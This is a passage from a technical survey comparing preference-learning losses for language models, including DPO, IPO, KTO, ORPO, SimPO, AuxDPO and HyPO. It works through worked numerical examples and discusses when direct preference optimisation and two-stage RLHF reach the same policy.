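for every prompt. With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77. The optimal policy therefore makes responses above the 77th percentile more likely, up to a factor of ten for the very best, and cuts the median response to about 7% of its former probability. An outlying score from the reward model can't raise any response by more than that factor.

QRPO is an exact regression for the quantile reward, not for the original reward. Estimating the quantiles also requires sampling and scoring several reference responses per prompt before training. On the LeetCode problems, QRPO had an average pass rate of 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL.

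### Ranking losses from 2023

Two early methods started from the wish to replace PPO with something simpler, without using the formula for π*. SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) came out slightly before DPO, according to Lambert. It reuses the preference data collected for reward models, and its loss is

max( 0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x) ) − λ log π(y_SFT|x)

The first part of the SLiC-HF loss is a hinge loss, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one until it is higher by δ. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes one version that trains directly on the human pairs and another that samples and ranks new responses. The second part raises the log-probability of a response from the supervised data. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based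 RL*, write this term as a cross-entropy from the reference policy, which equals the forward KL divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. SLiC-HF thus keeps a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but its KL divergence runs in the opposite direction to PPO's.

RRHF (rank responses to align human feedback) works with several scored responses per prompt. It gives each response its average log-probability per token, s = log π(y|x) / |y|, where |y| is the number of tokens. Its loss is

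Σ max( 0, s_i − s_j ) − log π(y_best|x)

with the sum over pairs in which response j has the higher reward. The ranking part is zero as soon as the order is right, so the size of the reward difference has no effect. The second part is ordinary fine-tuning on the best response, which makes RRHF a form of best-of-n training with an added ranking loss.

A later version of SLiC replaces the log-probabilities with log-ratios to the reference policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this version as a hinge-loss variation of DPO. It still doesn't recover π*, because that would require the best log-ratio gap for a pair to depend on how strongly people prefer one response. The next table gives the gap, in nats, that minimises each loss with β = 0.1 when labellers disagree about a pair.

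| Share who prefer y_w | DPO | IPO | Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − β × gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 | 10 or more |

The hinge loss treats a narrow majority and a large one alike.

### IPO and its finite target

IPO (identity preference optimisation) keeps the KL-regularised objective but replaces the reward with the probability that people prefer a response to one drawn from a fixed policy μ, usually the one that produced the data. This avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption. The optimal log-ratio gap between two responses is the difference between their win probabilities, divided by β.

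Nobody knows those probabilities, but each comparison gives a noisy estimate: 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. IPO counts every pair in both orders. With the winner first, the target gap is 1/β. With the loser first, the target is 0. The best compromise is halfway between them, which gives the loss

( gap − 1/(2β) )²

where the gap is the log-ratio of y_w minus that of y_l. With β = 0.1, the target is 5 nats, which multiplies the reference policy's odds between the two responses by about 148. A pair with a gap of 6, like the one in the earlier DPO calculation, has already gone too far, so IPO narrows the gap while DPO keeps widening it.

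IPO gives the exact optimum for its own reward if both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ and the policy can represent that optimum. This optimum differs from the standard RLHF policy. In the three-response example, with μ equal to the reference policy, C wins 76% of the time and A wins 35%. With β = 0.1, the optimal gap between them is 4.1 nats, whereas the original rewards of 2 and 0 give 20. The policy therefore moves much less from the reference under IPO at the same β.

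Descriptions also differ in how they scale the loss. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives it as (β × gap − 1/2)², which has the same minimum but gradients 100 times smaller when β = 0.1.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of a finite target by training a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts with a logistic loss, as in DPO, and with a squared loss, as in IPO. Summary quality, as judged by a Gemini model, at first improved at a similar rate with both losses. It then stayed stable with the squared loss, but with the logistic loss it peaked after about 2,000 steps and collapsed. By the end of training, the average gap was about 73 nats with DPO and under 5 with the squared loss and a reference policy. Early stopping would have avoided most of DPO's decline, so the result favours the squared loss mainly for long runs.

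### KTO and single labels

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, 2024) needs no pairs. Each response has a label of desirable or undesirable, and the name refers to prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes relative to a reference point. With ℓ for the response's log-ratio, the losses are

desirable: λ_D [ 1 − σ( β(ℓ − z₀) ) ]

undesirable: λ_U [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − ℓ) ) ]

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the training batch and is treated as a constant in the gradient. The weights λ_D and λ_U can balance unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

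At π*, if z₀ is the exact KL for the prompt, the quantity inside σ is the response's reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. This is because βℓ equals r − β log Z(x) at π*, and averaging over responses from π* gives β KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = average reward − β log Z(x). Subtracting the second expression from the first cancels β log Z(x).

However, minimising the KTO loss doesn't lead to π*. If a share p of labellers call a response desirable and the two weights are equal, the average loss is linear in σ(β(ℓ − z₀)). If p is above one half, whether 60% or 90%, the loss keeps falling as ℓ rises above z₀. Kruzhilov lists KTO with log σ in place of σ. That version would have a finite target for ℓ whenever labellers disagree, because its loss is lowest where σ equals p.

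### ORPO and SimPO

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation, 2024) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. It uses q(y) = exp( log π(y|x) / |y| ), the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the odds q/(1 − q). Its loss is

−log q(y_w) − λ log σ( log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l) )

Suppose the chosen response has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and the rejected one has 16 tokens and a log-probability of −44. The averages per token are −2 and −2.75, so q is 0.135 for the chosen response and 0.064 for the rejected one. The odds are 0.157 and 0.068, a ratio of 2.3. Training increases that ratio and also directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

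SimPO (simple preference optimisation, 2024) drops the fine-tuning term. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, gives its loss as

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

For the same pair, with β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the value inside σ is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the loss is 0.31. The margin γ increases the difference needed to reach a given loss, but it doesn't cap the difference. If labels are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

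Neither method needs a reference model during training, which saves memory. A loss on plain log-probabilities is the same as a loss on log-ratios to a uniform reference policy, because a uniform π_ref cancels. Without length normalisation, the optimal policy under DPO's logistic loss would then be proportional to exp(r/β). In the three-response example with β = 1, that gives A, B and C probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. A uniform reference assigns equal probability to a fluent sentence and a random string of the same length. Unless the loss also has a likelihood term, only the starting model, a small learning rate and early stopping keep the policy near ordinary language.

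Agarwal and colleagues found that removing the reference policy from the squared loss made the summaries slightly but consistently worse. With the logistic loss, the versions with and without the reference policy did about equally well against the starting model before both collapsed.

Length normalisation moves SimPO further from the KL-regularised objective. Under that objective, one extra unit of reward raises a response's log-probability by 1/β relative to others, whatever its length. SimPO instead uses (β/|y|) log π(y|x) as the reward, so the increase is |y|/β, which is ten times larger for a 200-token response than for a 20-token one. This may usefully correct for the low total log-probability of long responses, but it doesn't follow from the formula for π*.

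### Which losses follow from the objective

The next table compares the losses on pairs and labels. "Exact" means the loss's minimum is the KL-regularised optimum, given enough data to connect all the responses and a policy that can represent that optimum. The other losses are heuristics.

| Loss | Reference policy | Finite target gap | Length normalisation | Absolute likelihood term | Relation to the objective |
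|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | only if labellers disagree | no | no | exact under Bradley–Terry |
| REBEL | yes, the previous policy | yes, from the rewards | no | no | exact for each round |
| IPO | yes | yes, 1/(2β) | no | no | exact with win probability as the reward |
| SLiC-HF | only in the added term | yes, stops at δ | no | yes | heuristic |
| RRHF | no | yes, stops at zero | yes | yes | heuristic |
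| KTO | yes | no | no | no, but compares each log-ratio with z₀ | heuristic that borrows the implicit reward |
| ORPO | no | only if labellers disagree | yes | yes | heuristic |
| SimPO | no | only if labellers disagree | yes | no | heuristic |

An exact derivation doesn't guarantee a better model, because real data rarely meet the conditions it assumes. Lambert considers the choice among these losses far less important than the starting model and the data. In Li's test of 20 variants, no alternative significantly outperformed DPO.

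## When the two routes give the same policy, and when they do not

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution and that the comparisons are enough to determine it. Real language models and datasets meet neither condition exactly. Swamy and colleagues show that if reward models and policies can express the same functions, fitting a reward model and optimising it exactly still gives the policy that maximum likelihood would have found directly.

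### The equivalence theorems

Their first theorem has no reference policy. Any policy can then double as a reward function, with the log-probability of a response as its reward. The direct route chooses the policy π̂ whose log-probabilities, used as rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, make the labels most probable. The two-stage route fits a reward model r̂ to the same labels and then maximises average reward plus the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are. (Up to a constant, an entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.)

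The proof takes three steps. Both routes begin by minimising the same loss over the same set of functions, so r̂ equals log π̂. With this reward, the objective of the reinforcement learning stage becomes

E[ log π̂(y|x) ] + entropy of π = −KL( π ‖ π̂ )

The highest possible value is zero, and only π̂ reaches it. Since π̂ belongs to the policy class, reinforcement learning returns π̂.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

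- The reward models and the policies express the same set of reward functions.
- Both routes use the same labels and the same Bradley–Terry likelihood.
- Both the likelihood fit and the reinforcement learning reach their exact optimum.
- Each optimisation problem has a single solution. Otherwise the two routes share a set of solutions.
- There is no reference policy, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1.

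The two routes do not need a large dataset, good coverage or labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model to give the same policy. If the data are flawed, both routes produce the same flawed policy.

A second theorem adds the reference policy, so it covers DPO rather than plain maximum likelihood. It also assumes that the policy class contains the best of all possible distributions for the loss with the reference policy and the best for the loss without it. This assumption is needed because DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio, while the theorem's reward models express log-probabilities. To match them, the policy class must contain the normalised product of π̂ and π_ref, which is not guaranteed even if it contains both policies.

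This assumption is unnecessary if the reward models are parameterised as log-ratios instead. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou et al., 2025) proves that the two routes then perform equally well, even if neither the true reward nor the optimal policy is in its model class. The fitted reward is β times the log-ratio of the DPO policy to the reference policy, so its partition function is 1 and the KL-regularised objective reduces to −β KL(π ‖ π̂), where π̂ is now the DPO policy.

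In a related result, Swamy and colleagues prove that SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) with a linear loss has the same expected update as supervised fine-tuning. SPIN treats human-written responses as chosen and the model's own samples as rejected. With a linear loss, the rejected samples contribute the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own responses, which is zero, so sampling them only adds noise.

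In their experiments, online training still beat offline DPO, so at least one assumption must fail in practice. The most obviously unrealistic assumptions are that optimisation is exact and that there is only one solution. When labellers compare only two of three responses, for example, many policies achieve the lowest loss. The theorems then guarantee that the two routes have the same set of solutions, but not that training finds the same one.

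### Whether DPO allows more solutions than PPO

Xu and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They state that every policy PPO can find with exact reward modelling and exact optimisation also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that minimises that loss.

The first half follows from the formula for the optimal policy. If π is optimal for a fitted reward r̂, its implicit reward differs from r̂ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the two rewards predict the same preferences and have the same loss. The paper supports the second half with a counterexample that has three responses and a single comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂.

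| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO's solution | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If a policy gives y₁ and y₂ probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log( 1 + (b/a)^β ). The loss is lowest when b is zero and a is positive, regardless of the probability of y₃. PPO can't produce the policy in the middle row, because the KL divergence is infinite for any policy that gives y₃ a positive probability.

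The counterexample depends on the reference policy giving y₃ zero probability. Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero, and the theorem by Rafailov and colleagues on implicit rewards requires a positive reference probability for every response. Changing the example to meet that requirement removes the difference between the two routes. In the changed example, the reference policy gives y₃ a 2% probability, and β is 1.

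| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| A policy with a low DPO loss | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| Its implicit reward, shifted to make y₁ zero | 0 | −4.6 | 5.4 |

The policy's DPO loss is 0.01. A separate reward model that outputs 0, −4.6 and 5.4 has the same loss, because the only comparison in the data doesn't involve y₃. The KL-regularised optimum for that reward model is the policy in the middle row, so two-stage training can also put 90% of its probability on a response that nobody has judged.

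The same argument works for any positive reference policy. Every policy that minimises the DPO loss is the KL-regularised optimum for its own implicit reward, and this reward minimises the reward-modelling loss. If the reward model can express every reward function, the two routes have the same solutions, as the equivalence theorems imply. When β is small, a response with a very low reference probability can still become likely under the optimal policy. Suppose the reference policy gives y₃ a one-in-a-billion chance and y₁ a 50% chance. With β = 0.1, a reward model that scores y₃ only 2.2 above y₁ makes y₃ about seven times as likely as y₁ under the optimal policy.

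Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models can overvalue responses unlike those in the data, but they argue that PPO has extra protection because it samples such responses during training and applies the KL penalty to them. To test this, they trained small networks on 8 prompts and 8 possible responses, with comparisons for only some of the pairs. Both DPO and the reward model gave high values to some responses outside the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas PPO kept such responses unlikely and learned the best policy.

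The two routes can have identical sets of solutions and still produce this result, because it depends on which solution each network reached. The drift towards unseen responses that researchers observe with DPO must therefore come from which of the equally good solutions training leads to, or from networks that can't express every function.

### When the policy can't express the true reward

A neural network can produce only some distributions, so its log-ratios can match only some reward functions. If the true reward isn't among them, DPO is misspecified in the statistical sense. It then finds the closest available fit, and that fit depends on which pairs labellers compare most often.

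Gopalan and colleagues construct an example in which this makes the policy worse than the reference. Three responses, a₁, a₂ and a₃, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3.

Raising θ makes a₁ more likely and a₂ less likely. The implicit reward of a₁ minus that of a₃ is βθ, and that of a₂ minus that of a₃ is −βθ. The true differences are 1 and 2, so no value of θ can match both. If almost all comparisons are between a₁ and a₃, DPO fits the first difference by setting βθ to 1. This correctly ranks a₁ above a₃ but lowers the probability of a₂, the best response.

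The next table works out the result with β = 1 and unlimited, correctly generated labels.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between a₁ and a₃ | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | 20.5% | 48.1% | 31.4% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between a₁ and a₂ | 18.6% | 50.7% | 30.7% | 2.20 |
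| RLHF with the true reward, same policy class | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 2.42 |
| RLHF with the true reward, any policy | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% | 2.58 |

Only the mix of comparisons changes DPO's outcome here, and someone training on a public dataset can't control that mix. More data or a better optimiser wouldn't help. The reference policy already gives every response a probability of one third, so good coverage isn't enough either.

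With an accurate reward model, RLHF can't lower the average reward below the reference policy's, whatever the policy class. The reference policy is always available and has no KL penalty, so the best policy's reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference policy's reward. To learn the rewards accurately, the reward model must be flexible enough to fit all three comparisons at once and have enough labels for each, in which case the mix of comparisons no longer matters.

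A reward model with the same limits as the policy would have the same problem. If it could only output rewards of the form (c, −c, 0), it would learn (1, −1, 0), because nearly all comparisons are between a₁ and a₃. Reinforcement learning would then return the same bad policy as DPO, with 66.5% on a₁ and 9.0% on a₂, as the equivalence theorem implies. In this example, RLHF does better only because its reward model can express more than the policy can.

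### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified loss that adds a separate adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the data. These numbers can account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, so that part no longer distorts the fit.

Without restriction, the extra numbers δ(x, y) could account for the whole reward and leave the policy unchanged. The loss therefore penalises them unless the average of δ(x, y) ∇ log π_ref(y|x) is zero. When β is large and the policy stays near the reference, adding rewards that meet this condition does not change the RLHF solution.

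In the three-response example, the gradient of the log-probability at the reference policy is 1 for a₁, −1 for a₂ and 0 for a₃. The condition therefore requires a₁ and a₂ to have the same δ. The true rewards split into two parts:

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1)

The policy can express the first part, with βθ = −0.5, and the extra numbers can absorb the second, so AuxDPO moves the policy towards a₂ whatever the mix of comparisons. It matches RLHF closely only for large β. With β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5, while the best value is about −1.

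In one test, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. The model scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro instead, it scored 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO. The comparison doesn't include two-stage RLHF, so it doesn't show whether AuxDPO gets closer than DPO to the RLHF solution.

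The theory also fits the practical version only loosely. The practical version adds two numbers, the δs, for each pair, and Gopalan and colleagues expect far fewer pairs than model parameters. If the responses' gradients are linearly independent, the penalty is zero only when every δ is zero, which reduces the method to ordinary DPO. The δs then have an effect only because the penalty has a limited weight. A network with that many parameters can probably also fit every label in its training data, in which case misspecification is less of a problem than overfitting.

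### Which limitation favours which route

Shi and colleagues compare the two routes for every combination of limited and unlimited model classes. They measure performance by the KL-regularised objective with the true reward, and assume unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy match the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both routes find the optimal policy |
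| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy available; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the optimal policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, but both classes express the same rewards | The routes perform equally well |
| No | No, and one class is more expressive | Either route can win |

The example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 belongs in the second row. In the third row, RLHF passes the preferences through a reward model that can't represent them, and reinforcement learning can't recover the information this loses. In the last row, neither route is always better, even when one class contains everything the other can express. A larger class fits the preferences more closely, but the closest fit doesn't always give the best policy.

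Collecting new comparisons during training changes only some of these results. In online DPO, the current policy helps determine which pairs are labelled, and this changes the weight of each comparison in the loss. Shi and colleagues give an example from the fourth row in which this makes online DPO better than both RLHF and offline DPO. In their example from the second row, online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to make the DPO gradient resemble that of the KL-regularised objective.

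They argue that, at equal size, a policy is more likely than a reward model to be too limited. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy has to choose each token, and the optimal choice depends on everything that could follow:

π*(next token) ∝ π_ref(next token) × exp( q*/β )

For the last token, q* is the reward of the finished response. For earlier tokens, q* is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(q*/β) over the next token, drawn from the reference policy. The policy therefore has to represent both the reward and the reference model's likely continuations, even if the reward is simple.

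Developers don't always use a reward model and policy of equal size, though. InstructGPT used a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of up to 175 billion, which makes a limited reward model more plausible.

Shi and colleagues also tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, and lost when only the reward model was limited. It also lost when both were limited, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. The results agree with the theory, but the unlimited reward model was the harmlessness classifier itself, so RLHF had a perfect reward, which no real project has.

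### Limited data

Even when both classes contain the right answer, it may be easier to learn in one than in the other from a limited number of comparisons. Shi and colleagues study two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k out of d features. If a reward model is trained on n comparisons with a penalty that favours solutions with few active features, its squared error in predicted reward differences is at most on the order of √(k log d / n). The DPO policy has to learn q* for the first token, which also depends on the second tokens that the reference policy would produce, so nearly all d features can matter and the error is at least on the order of d/n.

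With 10,000 features, of which 5 matter, and 20,000 comparisons, the reward model's error is at most about 0.05 and DPO's is at least 0.5, ignoring constant factors. The reward model's advantage is certain only for limited data, because DPO's lower bound, d/n, shrinks faster than the reward model's upper bound, √(k log d / n), as n grows. In this example the two bounds are equal at about 2.2 million comparisons, and beyond that they no longer show which route is better.

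The comparison also depends on the example. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work by Nika and colleagues on linear rewards without this sparse structure, where the statistical error is on the order of √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO, so DPO's error falls faster as data accumulate. A reward model needs less data when the reward has a simple structure that the policy lacks and the training method can find it.

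Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large both as a reward model and with DPO, using between 1,000 and 9,000 labelled pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model predicted preferences for overall quality and safety better than DPO's implicit reward did.

Swamy and colleagues state the same idea in a third theorem. If the reward-modelling stage searches only a set of simple reward functions, and the policy class can represent the optimal policy for the fitted reward, two-stage training returns the maximum-likelihood policy among those optimal for some simple reward. DPO has to search all policies, including many that are optimal only for complicated rewards. Both routes maximise likelihood, but the two-stage route searches a smaller set of policies and so needs fewer comparisons. Nobody knows how to impose the same restriction on DPO directly, since that would require knowing which policies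 are optimal for simple rewards.

This would explain how a reward model can help without adding any human information. The explanation depends on a hypothesis that Swamy and colleagues adopt, that neural networks learn simple reward functions from fewer examples.

### Does the optimal policy have to prefer the chosen response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different condition. They claim that the two routes optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one for every pair in the data.

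Let the probability gap be log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which is positive when the policy is more likely to write the chosen response. By the formula for the optimal policy,

optimal gap = reference gap + Δr/β

where Δr is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, the reward difference may be too small to reverse the order.

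Suppose Δr = 1, β = 0.5 and the reference gap is −3, so the reference policy is 20 times as likely to write the rejected response. The optimal gap under RLHF is −3 + 1/0.5 = −1, so the optimal policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected response. This violates the condition, so according to Yang and colleagues DPO should have a different optimum.

It doesn't. With a reward difference of 1, 73% of labels favour the better response. For a policy with gap g, the average DPO loss is

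−0.73 log σ( 0.5(g + 3) ) − 0.27 log σ( −0.5(g + 3) )

The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed 73%. That requires 0.5(g + 3) = 1, so g = −1, the same gap as under RLHF. The calculation does not depend on the sign of the optimal gap.

The error is in the proof that the condition is necessary. Yang and colleagues take the RLHF optimum, make the chosen response slightly more likely and the rejected one less likely, and show that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the labels that favour the chosen response. In the example, raising the gap from −1 to 0 lowers the loss on those labels from 0.31 to 0.20 but raises it on the other 27% from 1.31 to 1.70, so the average loss rises from 0.58 to 0.60.

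Their step also doesn't use the assumption that the condition fails. It would therefore also apply to a policy that strongly prefers the chosen response, where it would contradict the other half of their theorem. The next table shows both cases with Δr = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Reference gap | Is their condition met? | RLHF optimum, true reward | DPO optimum, 73% of labels favour y_w | DPO optimum, all labels favour y_w |
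|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | No | −1 | −1 | no finite gap |
| 0 | Yes | 2 | 2 | no finite gap |

The "if and only if" therefore fails in both directions. The two optima agree whenever labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, even if the condition fails. If every pair has a single label, DPO has no finite optimum, even when the condition holds. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO works whatever the sign of the gap, and they base their argument on DPO pushing the gap towards infinity. This happens because the labels are one-sided, and such labels affect an unrestricted reward model in the same way.

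### Weak reference policies

The warning about weak reference policies is still valid. In the example, DPO's implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, with the chosen response ahead by 1, but the policy still mostly generates the rejected response. High accuracy on preference pairs therefore does not guarantee that the model has stopped producing the worse answer. RLHF has the same limitation, and a better reference policy or a smaller β can remedy it in both routes. With β = 0.2, the optimal gap in the example would be +2.

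A weak reference policy can also slow DPO when labels are one-sided, because a pair's weight in the gradient falls as the chosen response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected response's. With β = 0.1 and a reference gap of −47, the weight has fallen to 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally likely. Training may stop before that point, when the loss is low but the policy still favours the rejected response.

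Yang and colleagues found that their condition failed for 45.5% of pairs when they tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback with β = 0.1. This number is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the reference gaps had a standard deviation of about 47 nats, and much of that may come from differences in length, since a model can easily give a good long answer a lower total probability than a bad short one. Second, the average of Δr/β was only 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the chosen response just 50.5% of the time at that difference, so the scores were probably not on the scale the formula requires.

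They also deliberately weakened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. From each weakened policy, they then ran DPO on the remaining pairs and compared it with their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO). CPO requires the chosen response to lead by an extra margin, which is larger for responses to which the reference policy assigns low probability. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% respectively, while CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%.

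The experiment suggests that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor. But CPO optimises a different objective, which favours a larger probability gap as well as a high reward, so its success is not evidence that DPO misses the KL-regularised optimum. Testing whether DPO misses it would require a PPO run from the same weakened reference policies, with the same β and a reward model fitted to the same pairs.

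## What the direct loss does not control without sampling

PPO applies its KL penalty to responses sampled from the current policy, so a shift towards new text appears in the next batch. DPO computes log-ratios only for the responses in its dataset, so its loss does not measure what the policy generates outside that dataset.

### A lower loss with more drift

Suppose β is 1, the reference policy gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the data consist of one pair, in which response 1 beat response 2.

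| Policy | DPO loss | KL from the reference | Part of the KL from responses 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 1%, 89% | 0.095 | 1.15 | −0.18 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.288 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 73%, 7%, 20% | 0.095 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The first policy has a lower loss than the second because it makes response 1 ten times as likely as response 2, rather than three times. It also moved most of its probability to response 3, which nobody judged, but this doesn't affect the loss. The third policy has the same loss as the first, with about a quarter of the divergence.

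With PPO, 89% of the samples from the first policy would be response 3, and the penalty would reduce the reward for each by log 4.45, or about 1.49. Computing the penalty on the dataset's responses instead would give the first policy a bonus for making both of them less likely, as the last column shows, because only response 3 incurs a positive penalty and it is not in the dataset.

If each response had its own parameter, DPO would not drift like this. A training step would raise the score of response 1, lower that of response 2 by the same amount and leave that of response 3 unchanged. The policy would reach the ten-to-one ratio with the three responses at 79%, 8% and 13%. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so an update based on two of them also changes the scores of the others.

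### Coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ask how well the data must cover the possible responses for each route to find a good policy. They assume the pairs come from the reference policy, and they measure coverage by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If this ratio is at most C, a reward function's mean squared error on the policy's responses is at most C times its mean squared error on the reference policy's responses.

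That factor can matter a lot. Suppose a reward model is wrong by 10 units on a response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 times, and right about everything else. Its mean squared error is 0.01 on the reference policy's responses, but 100 on the responses of a policy that always gives that response.

Global coverage requires the ratio to be at most C for every possible policy, including one that always gives the reference policy's least likely response. C is then one divided by the lowest reference probability. In the three-response example C is 5, but for a language model it is extremely large. Local coverage requires this bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

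Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is enough for DPO to come close to the optimal policy, provided its implicit reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses. Without global coverage, DPO can produce a policy with infinite KL divergence from the reference policy. Their proof, like Xu and colleagues' counterexample, uses a response with zero probability under the reference policy, but they also require the implicit reward to be nearly right on the data.

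For RLHF, local coverage is enough if the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R. The best policy's average reward is then at most 2R above the reference policy's. Its KL penalty can't exceed that gain, so its KL divergence is at most 2R/β.

The separation therefore depends on limiting the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit reward. Song and colleagues defend this by pointing out that practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas there is no natural way to limit a policy class similarly. They also show that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if one could exclude every policy with a KL divergence above 2R/β.

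The limit can be very loose. It is 200 nats when scores lie between −5 and 5 and β = 0.05. A policy that always gives the same 100-token response is within that limit if the reference policy gives those tokens a geometric mean probability of at least 13.5%.

Even a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage. If training raises a response's probability from one in a billion to 10%, and the other responses keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is only 1.75 nats, but the probability ratio for that response is 100 million. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples from the policy to limit its divergence, but still assumes coverage separately.

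### Adding a sampled penalty to DPO

At each step, Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It then samples responses to some prompts from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence, which DPO does not measure, and adds λ times this estimate to the loss. The sampled responses need no labels, so HyPO requires neither a reward model nor a value network. The log-ratios enter as fixed weights, like K1 in PPO's reward, so the KL gradient is correct on average. In the three-response example, any λ above about 0.18 gives the policy with 89% on response 3 a higher total loss than the 60%, 20%, 20% policy.

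They trained Pythia models for one epoch to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

In a second test, they trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (30.7% against 28.4%).

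HyPO still did worse than PPO on summarisation. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward function may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward. If so, the missing KL penalty explains only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

### Likelihood displacement

During likelihood displacement, the DPO loss still improves because rejected responses lose log-probability faster than chosen ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, consider displacement benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

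"Unintentional Unalignment" reports both harmful and harmless falls in the probability of the preferred answer, using a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement and called for a one-word answer. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes", which has the opposite meaning, was among the answers that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the gains went to variants with the same meaning, such as lower-case "yes". The size of the fall therefore doesn't show how harmful it is.

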